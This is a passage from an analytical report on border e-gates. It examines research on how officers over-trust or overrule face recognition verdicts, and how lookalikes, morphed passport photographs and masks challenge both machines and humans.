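In a second study with 497 people, Barragan and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm was right 95% of the time and others that it was right 65% of the time. All participants judged masked faces, and the verdicts were still random. The gap in c was 0.25 in the 95% group and 0.16 in the 65% group, both well below the 0.45 in the first study. The researchers conclude that making people aware of the machine's errors reduces the bias.

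The detailed results are less encouraging for catching impostors. When the machine's verdict was "same person", participants in the first study, who had read nothing about accuracy, wrongly accepted 33% of mismatches. Those who had read "95%" accepted 32%, and those who had read "65%" accepted 29%. The change was larger when the verdict was "different people", with wrong acceptances rising from 13% in the first study to 21% with "95%" and 24% with "65%". People followed the machine less, but mainly by ignoring it when it correctly flagged a mismatch. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants, but it gives little reason to think that a reminder about errors would help an operator notice a false match.

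### Two, five or ten seconds

An operator short of time might also rely on the machine, either because he has had less time to look at the faces or because accepting the verdict is quicker. Hua and colleagues tested 129 people online with 78 pairs of faces, half of them mismatches. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and the instructions gave this figure.

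| Time to view the faces | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points |

The first answers in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper. Less time made people less accurate on their own, but the system's help made up most of the difference. The gain from that help was clearly larger with two seconds than with ten, while the other differences could be due to chance. People changed their answers more often when they had less time (17.7% of pairs with two seconds, 14.8% with ten), partly because they had more wrong answers to correct.

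When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell from that of their first answers by 44% with two seconds, 45% with five and 31% with ten. These are relative falls, so a drop from 50% correct to 28% would count as 44%. The researchers had expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors. Accuracy did fall more with two or five seconds than with ten, but the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant. Each condition had only two wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

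People were more likely to adopt the system's mistakes when they were less sure of their own answer. On the pairs the system got wrong, people who had described their first answer as a guess switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been "definitely" sure. A wrong verdict therefore seems fairly unlikely to sway an officer who has already formed a firm view. But an impostor who gets past a good algorithm is likely to look enough like the passport's owner to leave the officer unsure.

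This was the second attempt at the experiment. The first used easier faces, and its results pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues think people did too well without help to benefit much from the system, so they chose harder faces for the second attempt. Their explanation is plausible, and they reported both attempts. But only one of the two experiments clearly showed that a machine helps more under time pressure, and the effect may hold only when the faces are difficult.

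These participants also gave an answer before they saw the verdict, while an e-gate operator may see the green light first. The experiment therefore measured how willing people are to change their minds, and provides less evidence about how a verdict affects the way they look at the faces.

### More realistic machines

Experiments with random verdicts or made-up errors don't show whether a machine that deserves some trust would bias people. In a separate series of experiments, Kokje and colleagues used the real output of a freely available algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. In the first experiment, the 94 participants were about 19 percentage points less accurate when the algorithm was wrong than when it was right. They were also less accurate with a wrong verdict than they were on average with no verdict.

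Part of that gap probably comes from the faces, since a pair that confuses an algorithm may be hard for people too. In this study, the researchers couldn't show the same pair with both a right and a wrong verdict without inventing one. The Kent and Maryland experiments are less realistic, but they measure the effect of the verdict itself more cleanly.

Mueller and colleagues used a more accurate system, and only 10% of their face pairs were mismatches. Compared with people who saw a similarity score, people who saw only the system's verdict were more inclined to answer "same" and more overconfident about difficult pairs. But the system made no errors on these faces, so the experiment couldn't measure how many false matches this tendency would let through.

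People seem to rely more on a machine when it is more accurate. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants relied more on the better of two algorithms, even though nobody had told them which was more accurate. In their own research, Kokje and colleagues told people that an algorithm was right 95% or 70% of the time, while keeping its real accuracy the same, and found no clear difference in how many answers people got right. Experience with a machine may influence people more than a stated accuracy figure does.

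Operators usually see gates make correct decisions. If a gate accepts three impostors along with 9,900 honest travellers, an operator sees about 3,300 correct green lights for every wrong one, and is unlikely to be told which one was wrong. Operators could therefore rely on the machine more at a border than in an experiment where one verdict in four is wrong. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments used a machine with an error rate that was this low but above zero.

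### What is known about serving officers

No published experiment appears to have measured how far a machine's verdict on a single pair of faces changes serving border officers' answers. The participants described above were students, online volunteers or members of the public.

The closest study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), tested staff who issue passports, using real passport photographs and the algorithm from their workplace. In this identification task, the algorithm picked out the eight faces in a database most similar to each applicant's, and the officer decided whether any of them was the same person. As Fysh and Bindemann point out, choosing among eight similar faces is different from checking a verdict on one pair, so the results don't apply directly to e-gates.

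Two other studies come close. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* tested how well border guards spot morphed passport photographs. They were right 64.7% of the time when they had a trusted live picture for comparison, but that figure doesn't measure how they responded to a machine's advice. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Italian police, studied the police's face search system, but their 180 participants were untrained.

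Officers could be more biased than volunteers, or less. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found that novices trusted a face recognition system more after working with it, and suggest that professionals who use one regularly might trust it even more. But Kokje and colleagues cite research in which people who considered themselves experts resisted a machine's advice because they were overconfident in their own ability. Officers also see their gates turn away honest travellers every day, which could teach them to distrust a red light while still trusting a green one.

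The stakes are different too, since an officer may have to explain why he let an impostor into the country. This could make him check more carefully. It could also make him less willing to overrule the machine, because an error is easier to defend if the machine made it too. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, and they used photographs instead of live travellers.

The size of the bias is uncertain even in the laboratory. In the Maryland experiment, people wrongly accepted 19% of mismatches without a verdict and 25% when the verdict was "same person". In the second Kent experiment, they accepted 31% with an "unresolved" label and 52% with a wrong "same" label. If those rates held at a border, an operator who carefully examined 100 impostors accepted by a gate would miss between 6 and 21 more of them because of the verdict. But everyone in these experiments had to look at each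 pair and give an answer. At most e-gates the barrier opens without waiting for the operator's answer, and an operator who doesn't look at the pictures will miss nearly all 100 impostors.

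## Why people also overrule a machine that is right

An officer can also overrule a machine that is right. Suppose a gate refuses an impostor, and the officer who takes over looks at the passport, decides that the likeness is good enough and lets the man through. Researchers call this disuse, which means rejecting or underusing a machine's output when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The border authority employs officers to correct the machine's mistakes, so overruling the machine is disuse only when the officer would make fewer errors by giving its verdict more weight.

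In experiments, the same group of people typically shows both disuse and automation bias within about twenty minutes, even though the two sound like opposites.

### Five experiments with a simulated machine

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested online volunteers in the UK. Everyone judged 84 pairs of faces without the machine's help, half of them mismatches, and then judged another 84. During the second set, some people saw the machine's decision under the question, while a control group saw the word "offline". The researchers told people to correct the machine when they thought it was wrong, and in four of the five experiments also told them its exact accuracy.

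The verdicts came from a real algorithm that had judged all 168 pairs correctly. To test whether people would catch errors, the researchers reversed some of its verdicts, usually on the pairs whose scores were closest to the threshold.

| What people saw | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, accuracy stated | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score, accuracy stated | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
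| Verdict, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Verdict, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Verdict, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Verdict, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Verdict, wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Verdict, wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every accurate machine improved people's answers by 6 to 11 percentage points, while the control groups barely changed. But no group did as well as its accurate machine would have done alone.

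In the first row, the machine was right on 82 of the 84 pairs, so someone who copied all its verdicts would have made two errors. People who saw its verdicts made about 14. At most two of those errors could have come from accepting a wrong verdict, so at least about 12 must have come from overruling a correct one.

The same people also followed the machine when it was wrong. When it wrongly called a mismatched pair "same", they were 15 points less accurate than people who had judged those pairs alone. When it wrongly called a same-person pair "different", accuracy fell by 5 points. Both figures are rough because only four pairs in the experiment carried a wrong verdict.

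In the last experiment, one machine made errors only on pairs that at least about 90% of people had judged correctly without help. The researchers expected people to catch these errors and so outscore the machine. Instead, people became less accurate on those pairs, and their overall score was again below the machine's.

The machine with 54.8% accuracy neither improved nor worsened people's performance, even when they knew only that it would be right on "most" pairs. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can roughly gauge a machine's accuracy by working with it. People gave the better machines more weight, but not enough. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues later compared the results with statistical models of joint decisions. According to Mueller and colleagues, people's performance fitted some of the least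 efficient models.

### How one habit produces both errors

People who rely on themselves when they feel sure, and on the machine when they don't, will overrule some correct machine decisions and accept some wrong ones. The habit is reasonable, but it works well only if they are usually right when they feel sure.

In the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues, whether people switched to the machine's answer depended heavily on their confidence in their own answers and hardly at all on whether the machine was right. When it was right, they switched on 30% of pairs after a guess and 6.7% after a "definitely". When it was wrong, they also switched far more often after a guess.

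People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since 26% of their "definitely" answers were wrong. The paper's counts imply that they kept at least two-thirds of these wrong answers when the machine correctly disagreed. Across all confidence levels, they gave up a wrong answer only about half the time when the machine correctly disagreed.

### A machine that made no errors

The volunteers in these experiments had some reason to overrule the machine, because they knew it would sometimes be wrong. Mueller and colleagues gave people much less reason. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of men's faces, including 16 mismatches, and used the unaltered output of a research algorithm from Imperial College London, which was right on every pair. In the instructions, they told participants that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier faces and that about 10% of the pairs would be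 mismatches.

The face pairs were difficult to judge. In a pilot with 30 people working without help, average accuracy was 64%, ranging from 23% to 97% across pairs. In the main experiments, people judged each pair first without help and then with the algorithm's output. Their accuracy improved with the output, but nobody reached 100%, even though anyone could have done so by copying the algorithm's answers.

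Since the machine made no errors, every wrong answer people gave with its help meant they had overruled a correct verdict. They also remained less accurate on mismatches than on same-person pairs, so they overruled a larger share of the machine's correct warnings than of its correct matches, as one would expect from the low-prevalence effect. At a border, overruling correct warnings is the more dangerous kind of disuse.

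One group of 54 people saw a similarity score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were about equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones (d′), but the group that saw only verdicts leaned more towards answering "same". This difference appeared within the first 40 pairs, even in the answers people gave before they saw the machine's output for that pair.

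A score shows people which matches are narrow, whereas bare "match" verdicts all look equally certain. People who saw scores became much more confident when the score was far from the threshold, but their confidence changed little when it was close. People who saw only verdicts became more confident by about the same amount on easy and difficult pairs. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score.

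Carragher and Hancock had found no clear benefit from adding a score. Their result may be compatible with that of Mueller and colleagues, because Carragher and Hancock's volunteers could answer only "same" or "different", which would hide a change in confidence. Half of their pairs were also mismatches, so people had less reason to drift towards "same". However, Mueller and colleagues recruited their two groups one after the other instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. A third group of 111 people, who judged the faces without a machine, leaned towards "same" about as much as the group that saw verdicts without scores. This suggests that the difference came more from the score reducing an existing leaning than from the verdict alone creating one.

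The third group's ratings help explain why people overrule correct verdicts. The group rated how similar the two faces in each pair looked, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the algorithm's scores (0.54 for same-person pairs), while ratings from different groups of people correlated with one another at around 0.9. A correct verdict can therefore look plainly wrong to almost everyone who sees the pair.

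### Trust and self-confidence

Some people use a machine's advice much better than others. In the main experiment of *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with a machine's help. The machine was right on 95% of the pairs it helped with, and participants knew this from the instructions. Their average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the machine, still below the machine's own 95%.

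Beforehand, 130 of the volunteers said they trusted the machine to help them and 30 said they didn't. Those who trusted it typically improved by 10 percentage points, and the others by about 6. But the machine made two errors in each set of pairs, and trust made these harder to catch. Both groups judged about 78% of such pairs correctly without a verdict, but seeing the wrong verdict lowered this to 53% among those who trusted the machine and 67% among those who didn't.

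People with more trust in the machine relative to their confidence in their own ability (trust minus self-confidence) also gained more from its help. Self-confidence had no clear relation to how well people matched faces, so a confident officer who often overrules the machine isn't necessarily skilled.

People even seemed to expect that they would underuse the machine. Although they knew it was right 95% of the time, they predicted on average that they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 thought they would do better than the machine alone.

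Thirty-seven people beat the machine, and 15 of them got every pair right. Another 37 equalled its score. Eight of these accepted every verdict, while another eight corrected both of the machine's errors but overruled two correct verdicts. The people who equalled or beat the machine had generally scored above average without its help, and those who scored higher with the machine also tended to trust it more. These results suggest a way to select staff, but the test was fairly easy, and the machine made only two errors per person, too few to show who can catch errors reliably.

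People trusted the machine slightly more after using it, with the average rating rising from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Of the 30 who hadn't trusted it, 14 now said it had helped them. Participants had received no feedback on their answers, so their trust grew without any proof that the machine was right. Their self-confidence rose by about the same amount, from 5.9 to 6.3, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

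Mueller and colleagues found no link between trust and use of the machine, but they asked about attitudes to AI in general. An officer's general view of AI may be a poor guide to how he will treat a particular gate.

### What refusals could teach an officer

At a border, refusals could encourage disuse because most of the travellers an officer sees refused are honest. Suppose 20,000 travellers use the gates and two of them are impostors. With an FNMR of 1%, the gates refuse about 200 honest travellers. They also nearly always refuse both impostors, because an ordinary impostor has a 99.9% chance of refusal at Frontex's maximum FMR of 0.1%. A well-chosen lookalike would be more likely to get through.

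If p is the share of travellers who are impostors, the share of refused travellers who are impostors is:

p(1 − FMR) ÷ [p(1 − FMR) + (1 − p) × FNMR]

Here p is 0.0001, so the calculation is:

0.0000999 ÷ (0.0000999 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A refusal makes it about 100 times as likely that the traveller is an impostor, but 99 out of 100 refused travellers are still honest. If the officer waved all 202 refused travellers through, he would make only two wrong decisions. If he compared every face carefully and misjudged 20% of them, he would make about 40, nearly all by holding up honest people. He would also have an 80% chance of catching each impostor, but that would barely reduce his total number of errors.

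The officer also learns more from one kind of error than the other. If he holds up an honest traveller, further checks will usually clear the person and he may hear about it, but he will probably never find out that he let an impostor through. He could reasonably come to see the gate's refusals as signs of bad lighting or an old photograph, and start waving people through after a glance. He would almost certainly be right about each traveller, but over time he would let through the impostors the gate had stopped.

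This last step is an inference, because no published field data appear to show how often officers admit refused travellers without a proper comparison. It fits the findings that people adjust to a machine's accuracy as they work with it and reject correct warnings when mismatches are rare. But officers have training and instructions that volunteers lack, and they may take refusals more seriously because they know the harm a missed impostor could do.

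### The argument for removing the human

If people spoil a good machine's results, a border authority might do better without them. Marginal Revolution's *Computers are Better at Recognizing Faces than Cyborgs* (2022) put Carragher and Hancock's result in those terms, where a cyborg is a person working with a computer. As an argument for removing the officer, it needs four premises:

1. The machine compares faces more accurately than an officer.
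2. The machine alone is more accurate than the machine and officer together.
3. The border authority should choose the arrangement that makes the fewest errors.
4. Comparing faces is all that the officer contributes.

There is strong evidence that the machine is more accurate than people when the pictures are good. The algorithm behind Carragher and Hancock's experiments scored 100% on a test where people averaged about 76%. But those pictures showed unobstructed faces from the front, and the result is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds of images. Grother warns that poor images can cause false matches as well as refusals. In his slides, both error rates rise as a face turns away from the camera, and a comparison using a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels gives two different people a high similarity score. A gate with a faulty camera may therefore be much less accurate than its algorithm's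 published results, so somebody needs to notice the fault. Identical twins also remain a problem.

Every experiment described in this section supports the claim that the machine alone does better than a person and machine together. However, they all tested members of the public, and researchers had planted most of the machine's errors. In each experiment, a person saw the machine's verdict and then made the final decision. Other arrangements, such as combining independent judgements statistically, may do better. Kokje and colleagues agree that humans currently seem to be the weaker link, but still see a need for them, particularly in ambiguous cases.

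Counting errors is a poor way to choose an arrangement, because letting in an impostor and delaying an honest traveller have very different costs. In the example of 20,000 travellers, a gate with no officer behind it would leave 200 honest people with no way into the country. A careful officer with a 20% error rate would reduce that to 40, while letting in 0.4 impostors on average. Suppose that letting in one impostor is as bad as wrongly refusing W honest travellers. The two arrangements are then equally good when:

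200 = 40 + 0.4W, so W = 400

Removing this officer would be an improvement only if one missed impostor were worse than 400 wrongly refused travellers. If the officer admitted everybody, the break-even point would be 100, because he would let in 200 honest travellers and both impostors. The argument is stronger for travellers the gate has accepted, because an officer who second-guessed all of those matches would stop many honest people for each impostor he caught.

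The weakest premise is that officers only compare faces. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't measure resistance to attack, and Grother points out that faces are easy to copy from social media or an ID card. An attacker may present a mask or a photograph to the camera, or use a passport with a morphed photo that the machine correctly finds similar to his face. An officer won't necessarily notice, but without one the border would depend entirely on the machine's defences.

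Documents also fail. If the chip in a passport is broken, the gate has no trustworthy photograph to compare with the traveller, and even a perfect face recognition algorithm can't verify them. An officer can examine the passport, ask questions and look for other evidence of identity.

Somebody must also answer for the decision. A traveller wrongly refused by the gate needs a person who can listen, look at the evidence and reverse the refusal. That is a good reason to keep an officer with real authority at the border, but it doesn't require him to recheck every match. If the border agency holds an operator responsible for thousands of approvals he has no time to examine, it blames him for machine errors he can't prevent.

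## Which machine errors an officer can still catch

An officer can stop an impostor the gate has accepted only if he doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 100 impostors, and an officer compares each one with the passport photograph. If he normally misses 15% of mismatches, and these 100 are no harder than usual, he will miss 15. But the gate accepted these people because it scored their faces as similar to the photographs. If they also look similar to him, he might miss 60. If he fails on exactly the same faces as the gate, he will miss all 100.

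Two checks have correlated errors when they tend to fail on the same cases. The share of impostors who get past both the gate and the officer is:

FMR × the officer's miss rate on the gate's false matches

The officer's miss rate on an ordinary face-matching test can't be used as the second number, because the only mismatches left for him to catch are those the gate scored as similar.

Officers and machines probably make some of the same errors, since two people who look alike will tend to get a high score and also deceive an officer. But people and machines judge likeness differently. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared super-recognisers, forensic examiners and deep neural networks, the kind of software behind modern face recognition. All three were about equally accurate, but the people and the networks disagreed about how similar faces were. Edakoth and colleagues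 add that a person can use a scar or a tattoo that an algorithm may ignore.

Such differences help only if the officer acts on them. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people often failed to correct the machine even on easy pairs.

### False matches from four commercial algorithms

Edakoth and colleagues measured how often people miss an algorithm's false matches. They used four commercial algorithms to compare 2,290 passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, leaving out comparisons between twins. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds marked off three ranges of scores, and from each range they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people.

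The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each used a tablet to view 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. They had no time limit and didn't see the algorithm's decision. They answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different people".

| FMR range of the false matches | Sensitivity (d′) | Wrongly accepted by reviewers |
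|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.81 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1.70 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 1.24 | 21% |

The middle percentage follows from the paper's figures for sensitivity and criterion. The first two ranges were about equally hard, and detection dropped clearly only in the strictest one. In their discussion, Edakoth and colleagues write that detection "dropped by more than half", but in their results it fell from about 91% to 79%, while misses more than doubled.

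The reviewers also rejected a third of the same-person pairs. These were the lowest-scoring genuine pairs above the strictest threshold, so they were harder than most. Even so, part of the reviewers' success in catching false matches came from being too ready to answer "different", which would delay many honest travellers at a gate.

The four algorithms had similar accuracy, with an FNMR of 1% or less at every threshold, but some algorithms' errors were harder to catch than others'. In the strictest range, the paper's figures imply that reviewers wrongly accepted about 17% of the false matches from two algorithms, 24% from a third and 29% from the fourth. A border authority that compared only the published error rates would see no reason to prefer one algorithm over another.

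However, each algorithm supplied only three pairs per range. With about 200 reviewers for each algorithm, the study shows how people judge those particular faces, but three other pairs from the same algorithm might have been easier or harder. The 21% for the strictest range comes from nine different pairs, because three appeared in two of the surveys.

The researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs, so a typical false match within each range is probably easier to catch than these were. Most other differences between the study and a real gate would make an officer do worse than the reviewers. The study's photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. Three-quarters of the pairs were mismatches, which encourages people to answer "different", while an officer almost never sees a mismatch. The officer also sees a green light beside every false match, which makes people more willing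 to accept it. Above all, the reviewers examined every pair, which no officer does at a row of gates.

### How many impostors get past both checks

The results could suggest that a border authority should loosen the threshold, so that the gate's errors are easier for officers to spot. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose that officers review every match and do as well as the volunteers did. With the gate set to an FMR of one in 1,000, about 9% of its false matches get past them:

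0.001 × 0.09 = 0.00009, or 9 in 100,000

With the gate set to an FMR of one in 100,000, about 21% get past them:

0.00001 × 0.21 = 0.0000021, or about 2 in a million

The stricter setting is therefore still about 40 times safer. It would be 100 times safer if officers caught the same share of errors at both settings, but they catch a smaller share at the stricter one because the faces are harder. The figure of 2 in a million may be slightly too low, because about a tenth of the false matches at that setting score above the one-in-a-million threshold, where Edakoth and colleagues tested no pairs. Even if officers missed all of those, only about 3 impostors in a million would get through.

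The officer contributes much less when the gate is stricter. Out of a million impostors, the looser gate accepts 1,000 and the officer catches about 910 of them, while the stricter gate accepts ten and he catches about eight. He still has to compare just as many faces, nearly all of them belonging to honest people.

These calculations assume that each impostor carries a random stranger's passport, but most impostors who get past a good gate will have prepared. They may have found a lookalike's passport, put a blended photograph into a genuine passport, or disguised themselves.

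### Lookalikes and twins

Modern passports are hard to alter, so an impostor may instead use the genuine passport of someone who looks similar, as *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains.

Choosing a lookalike defeats the ordinary meaning of an FMR. Take an invented case in which a smuggler has 1,000 stolen passports and gives each client the one that suits him best. If the gate's FMR is one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the passports would match a given client is:

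1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

At a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000, it is about 1%. A strict threshold is still well worth having, but it no longer limits successful impostors to one in 100,000.

Edakoth and colleagues searched a large set of faces and kept the most similar pairs, which is also much what the smuggler does. Their strictest range is therefore a better guide to a lookalike than an ordinary face-matching test. People found those pairs harder than those in the revised Glasgow Face Matching Test, where d′ is about 1.7.

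Identical twins are the extreme case, and the experiment left them out. If one twin travels on the other's passport, an officer would gain little by studying the photograph longer. The officer would need other evidence, such as fingerprints or an answer that doesn't fit the passport's owner.

### Morphed passport photographs

Two people can share a passport without closely resembling each other if its photograph is a morph, a blend of their two faces. *Face morphing attacks* describes a case in which a man with no criminal record applies for the passport, and an accomplice whose record prevents him from travelling then uses it.

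At the gate, the algorithm and the officer both compare the accomplice with a photo that is partly of him. The algorithm's threshold has to tolerate differences caused by ageing and poor lighting, so a morph can also pass. Because the attacker has changed the evidence that both checks rely on, their errors on morphs are strongly correlated.

Better face recognition hasn't solved the problem of morphs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, a report on a May 2026 workshop, the most accurate algorithms are still highly susceptible to them. Over seven years, leading developers' algorithms have come to make far fewer wrong refusals, but their vulnerability to morphs has improved little if at all. One likely reason is that an algorithm good at recognising a man in a ten-year-old photograph is also good at recognising him in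 a photograph that blends his face with someone else's. NIST's Mei Ngan told the workshop that if developers learn to tell twins apart, the morphing problem "may naturally go away".

People who don't expect morphs usually accept them. At the same workshop, the psychologist David Robertson described an experiment in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of morphs made equally from two faces. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that telling people about morphs made only a small difference. Morphs are also hard to spot when the real person is present. Technology Networks' *Two Fraudsters, One Passport* describes a test that imitated a border check, in which people detected 49% of the morphs, and 64% after learning more about morphing.

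The largest test of professionals is *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022). The researchers photographed 48 people in a studio and again at a real e-gate, then blended the faces of similar-looking pairs into morphs. Specialists retouched many of the morphs to remove traces such as a double outline around the iris. The researchers also printed and scanned copies, because many countries accept printed photographs. In the main experiment, 469 professionals and 103 students compared a trusted picture with a suspect one and decided whether the suspect one was a morph.

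| Group | Number of people | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% |
| Second-line document examiners | 40 | 68.6% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% |
| Staff who handle passport and visa applications | 150 | 63.5% |
| First-line document examiners | 38 | 60.8% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of morphs that people recognised as morphs and the share of genuine photographs they recognised as genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The professionals missed between 35% and 39% of the morphs, depending on how the researchers had prepared them, and mistook about 37% of genuine photographs for morphs. Border guards averaged 55.2% when they had no second picture for comparison.

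Because only 30 border guards took part, their average could easily be six points too high or too low. The list of trials shows that 384 of the 400 comparisons contained a morph, so the results for genuine photographs rest on very few pictures. At a border, most photographs are genuine, and nobody tells the officer that the next passport may contain a morph. Both differences suggest that guards would miss more morphs at work than they did in the experiment.

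Years of training in face comparison or document examination made no clear difference to accuracy. Practice during the experiment seemed to help more. Participants saw a running score as they worked, and their average accuracy rose from 57.5% in the first 100 comparisons to 69.5% in the last 100. They may have learned to spot traces of morphing, or some of the gain may have come from learning that nearly every pair contained a morph.

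Natural ability also helps people detect manipulated faces. Busch, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces?*, gave 89 super-recognisers and 92 typical people 15 seconds to look at each pair of pictures. Half of the suspect pictures in one task, and a quarter in the other, had been morphed, retouched or given a swapped face. The super-recognisers did better on both tasks. The published version, by Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2025), *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces*, adds that their advantage didn't come from working more slowly. But super-recognisers can still mistake an impostor for the right person. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, they leaned towards answering "same person" and were extremely confident when they misidentified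 someone.

Løvåsdal, who advises the Norwegian police, says in *Super-recognizers* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2025) that really good morphs are almost impossible for people or current algorithms to detect.

### Software that looks for morphs

A separate program can search for morphs in one of two ways. A single-image detector checks only the passport photograph for traces of blending. A differential detector compares that photograph with a trusted live picture, which an e-gate already takes.

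Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, report that single-image detectors can work well on morphs from software they trained on, but often do very badly on morphs from other software. A survey, *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (2026), describes the same weakness. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) found that printing and scanning also makes detection harder. Differential detectors are more consistent because they compare the identity of two faces instead of looking for traces left by a particular program.

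Godage and colleagues tested two differential detectors on their own pictures. One caught every morph and wrongly flagged only about 4% to 6% of genuine photographs, far better than the professionals. The other classified every picture as a morph, which made it useless. Detectors do less well in NIST's tests, which use a wider variety of morphs. In Ngan's example, a leading detector in 2026 catches roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of honest travellers.

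Suppose 10,000 people use gates with such a detector, and ten of them carry morphed passports. The detector flags about seven of the ten, along with about 100 honest travellers. An officer then has to work out which of the flagged travellers carry morphed passports. An officer who only looks at the pictures again may do little better than the border guards in the experiment.

Ngan and Grother recommend sending flagged travellers to the second line to gather new evidence. An officer there can take a better live photograph and run the comparisons again, look for a mole or scar that appears in only one of the pictures, and compare the shape of the ears. The most useful step may be to check fingerprints, if the passport chip contains them, because errors in fingerprint matching have little to do with the face. The passport office usually takes the prints in person from the applicant, so those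 of an accomplice who travels on the passport won't match.

Morph detection also produces false alarms, which add to the ordinary refusals at the gate. Ngan and Grother suggest that an authority could compensate by making the face comparison slightly less strict, but note that this may let in more ordinary impostors. Nobody knows how common morphs are. Border and immigration officers found the known cases through their traditional checks, so they can catch some morphs, but we can't tell from these cases how many they miss.

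### Masks and pictures held up to the camera

In a presentation attack, a person shows the camera something other than his own bare face, such as a mask or a picture on a screen. An officer is most useful against the obvious ones. A photograph on a tablet might deceive a gate with poor defences, but anyone watching the traveller would see him hold it up. The officer doesn't need to compare faces to catch this, but he does need to watch the gate and not just the two portraits on his screen.

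A realistic silicone mask is much harder to notice. In 2010, a young Asian man flew from Hong Kong to Canada disguised as an elderly white man whose passport he had stolen. He passed several identity checks at the airport, and a fellow passenger discovered the deception only after the man took the mask off during the flight (Robertson, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of hyper-realistic face masks*).

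In earlier experiments that Robertson and colleagues review, people who hadn't been warned about the masks never noticed them in photographs, and only 1.3% noticed one on a person in front of them. When researchers asked people to look for masks, those who had never heard of them spotted 55% in photographs and 43% in person. A gate may have software to detect masks, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that it doesn't always work. A mask that gets past the software could also get past the officer, especially one who isn't expecting it.

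### Uneven errors between groups of travellers

An average FMR can hide large differences between groups, such as the roughly fifteenfold gap between regions in Grother's results for young men. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, from the University of Notre Dame's Lucy Institute, reports that face recognition models are less accurate with races that were rare in their training data.

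*The Influence of the Other-Race Effect on Susceptibility to Face Morphing Attacks* (2022) suggests that people's difficulty with faces of other ethnicities may also affect how easily a morph deceives them.

Both weaknesses could affect the same travellers. An algorithm that learned mostly from European faces may work at an airport where most officers also grew up among European faces. In Grother's results, the FMR is one in 24,000 for one group and one in 1,550 for another. If officers missed 10% of false matches in the first group and 20% in the second, one impostor in 240,000 would get past both checks in the first group, and one in 7,750 in the second. These miss rates are invented, and Edakoth and colleagues broke their results down by threshold and algorithm, not by the ancestry of the faces. But an officer who performs well on average could still add the least protection for the groups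 in which the algorithm makes the most false matches.

Lower accuracy can also mean more wrong refusals for some groups. An officer can usually correct these after some delay, but an officer who finds faces from those groups hard to compare may repeat the machine's mistake and send an honest traveller to a second-line check.

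## Supervising a row of gates and taking over when they fail

The officer who might correct the machine's errors rarely has just one traveller to think about. At a British airport, one officer may watch ten gates while also dealing with jammed doors, database alerts and children. The officer's vigilance, workload and situational awareness affect what he is likely to miss.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something rare. The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested it in the 1940s by having people watch a pointer move round a dial in steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, although the task had got no harder. An impostor whom the gate accepts is much rarer than Mackworth's double steps, and harder to see.

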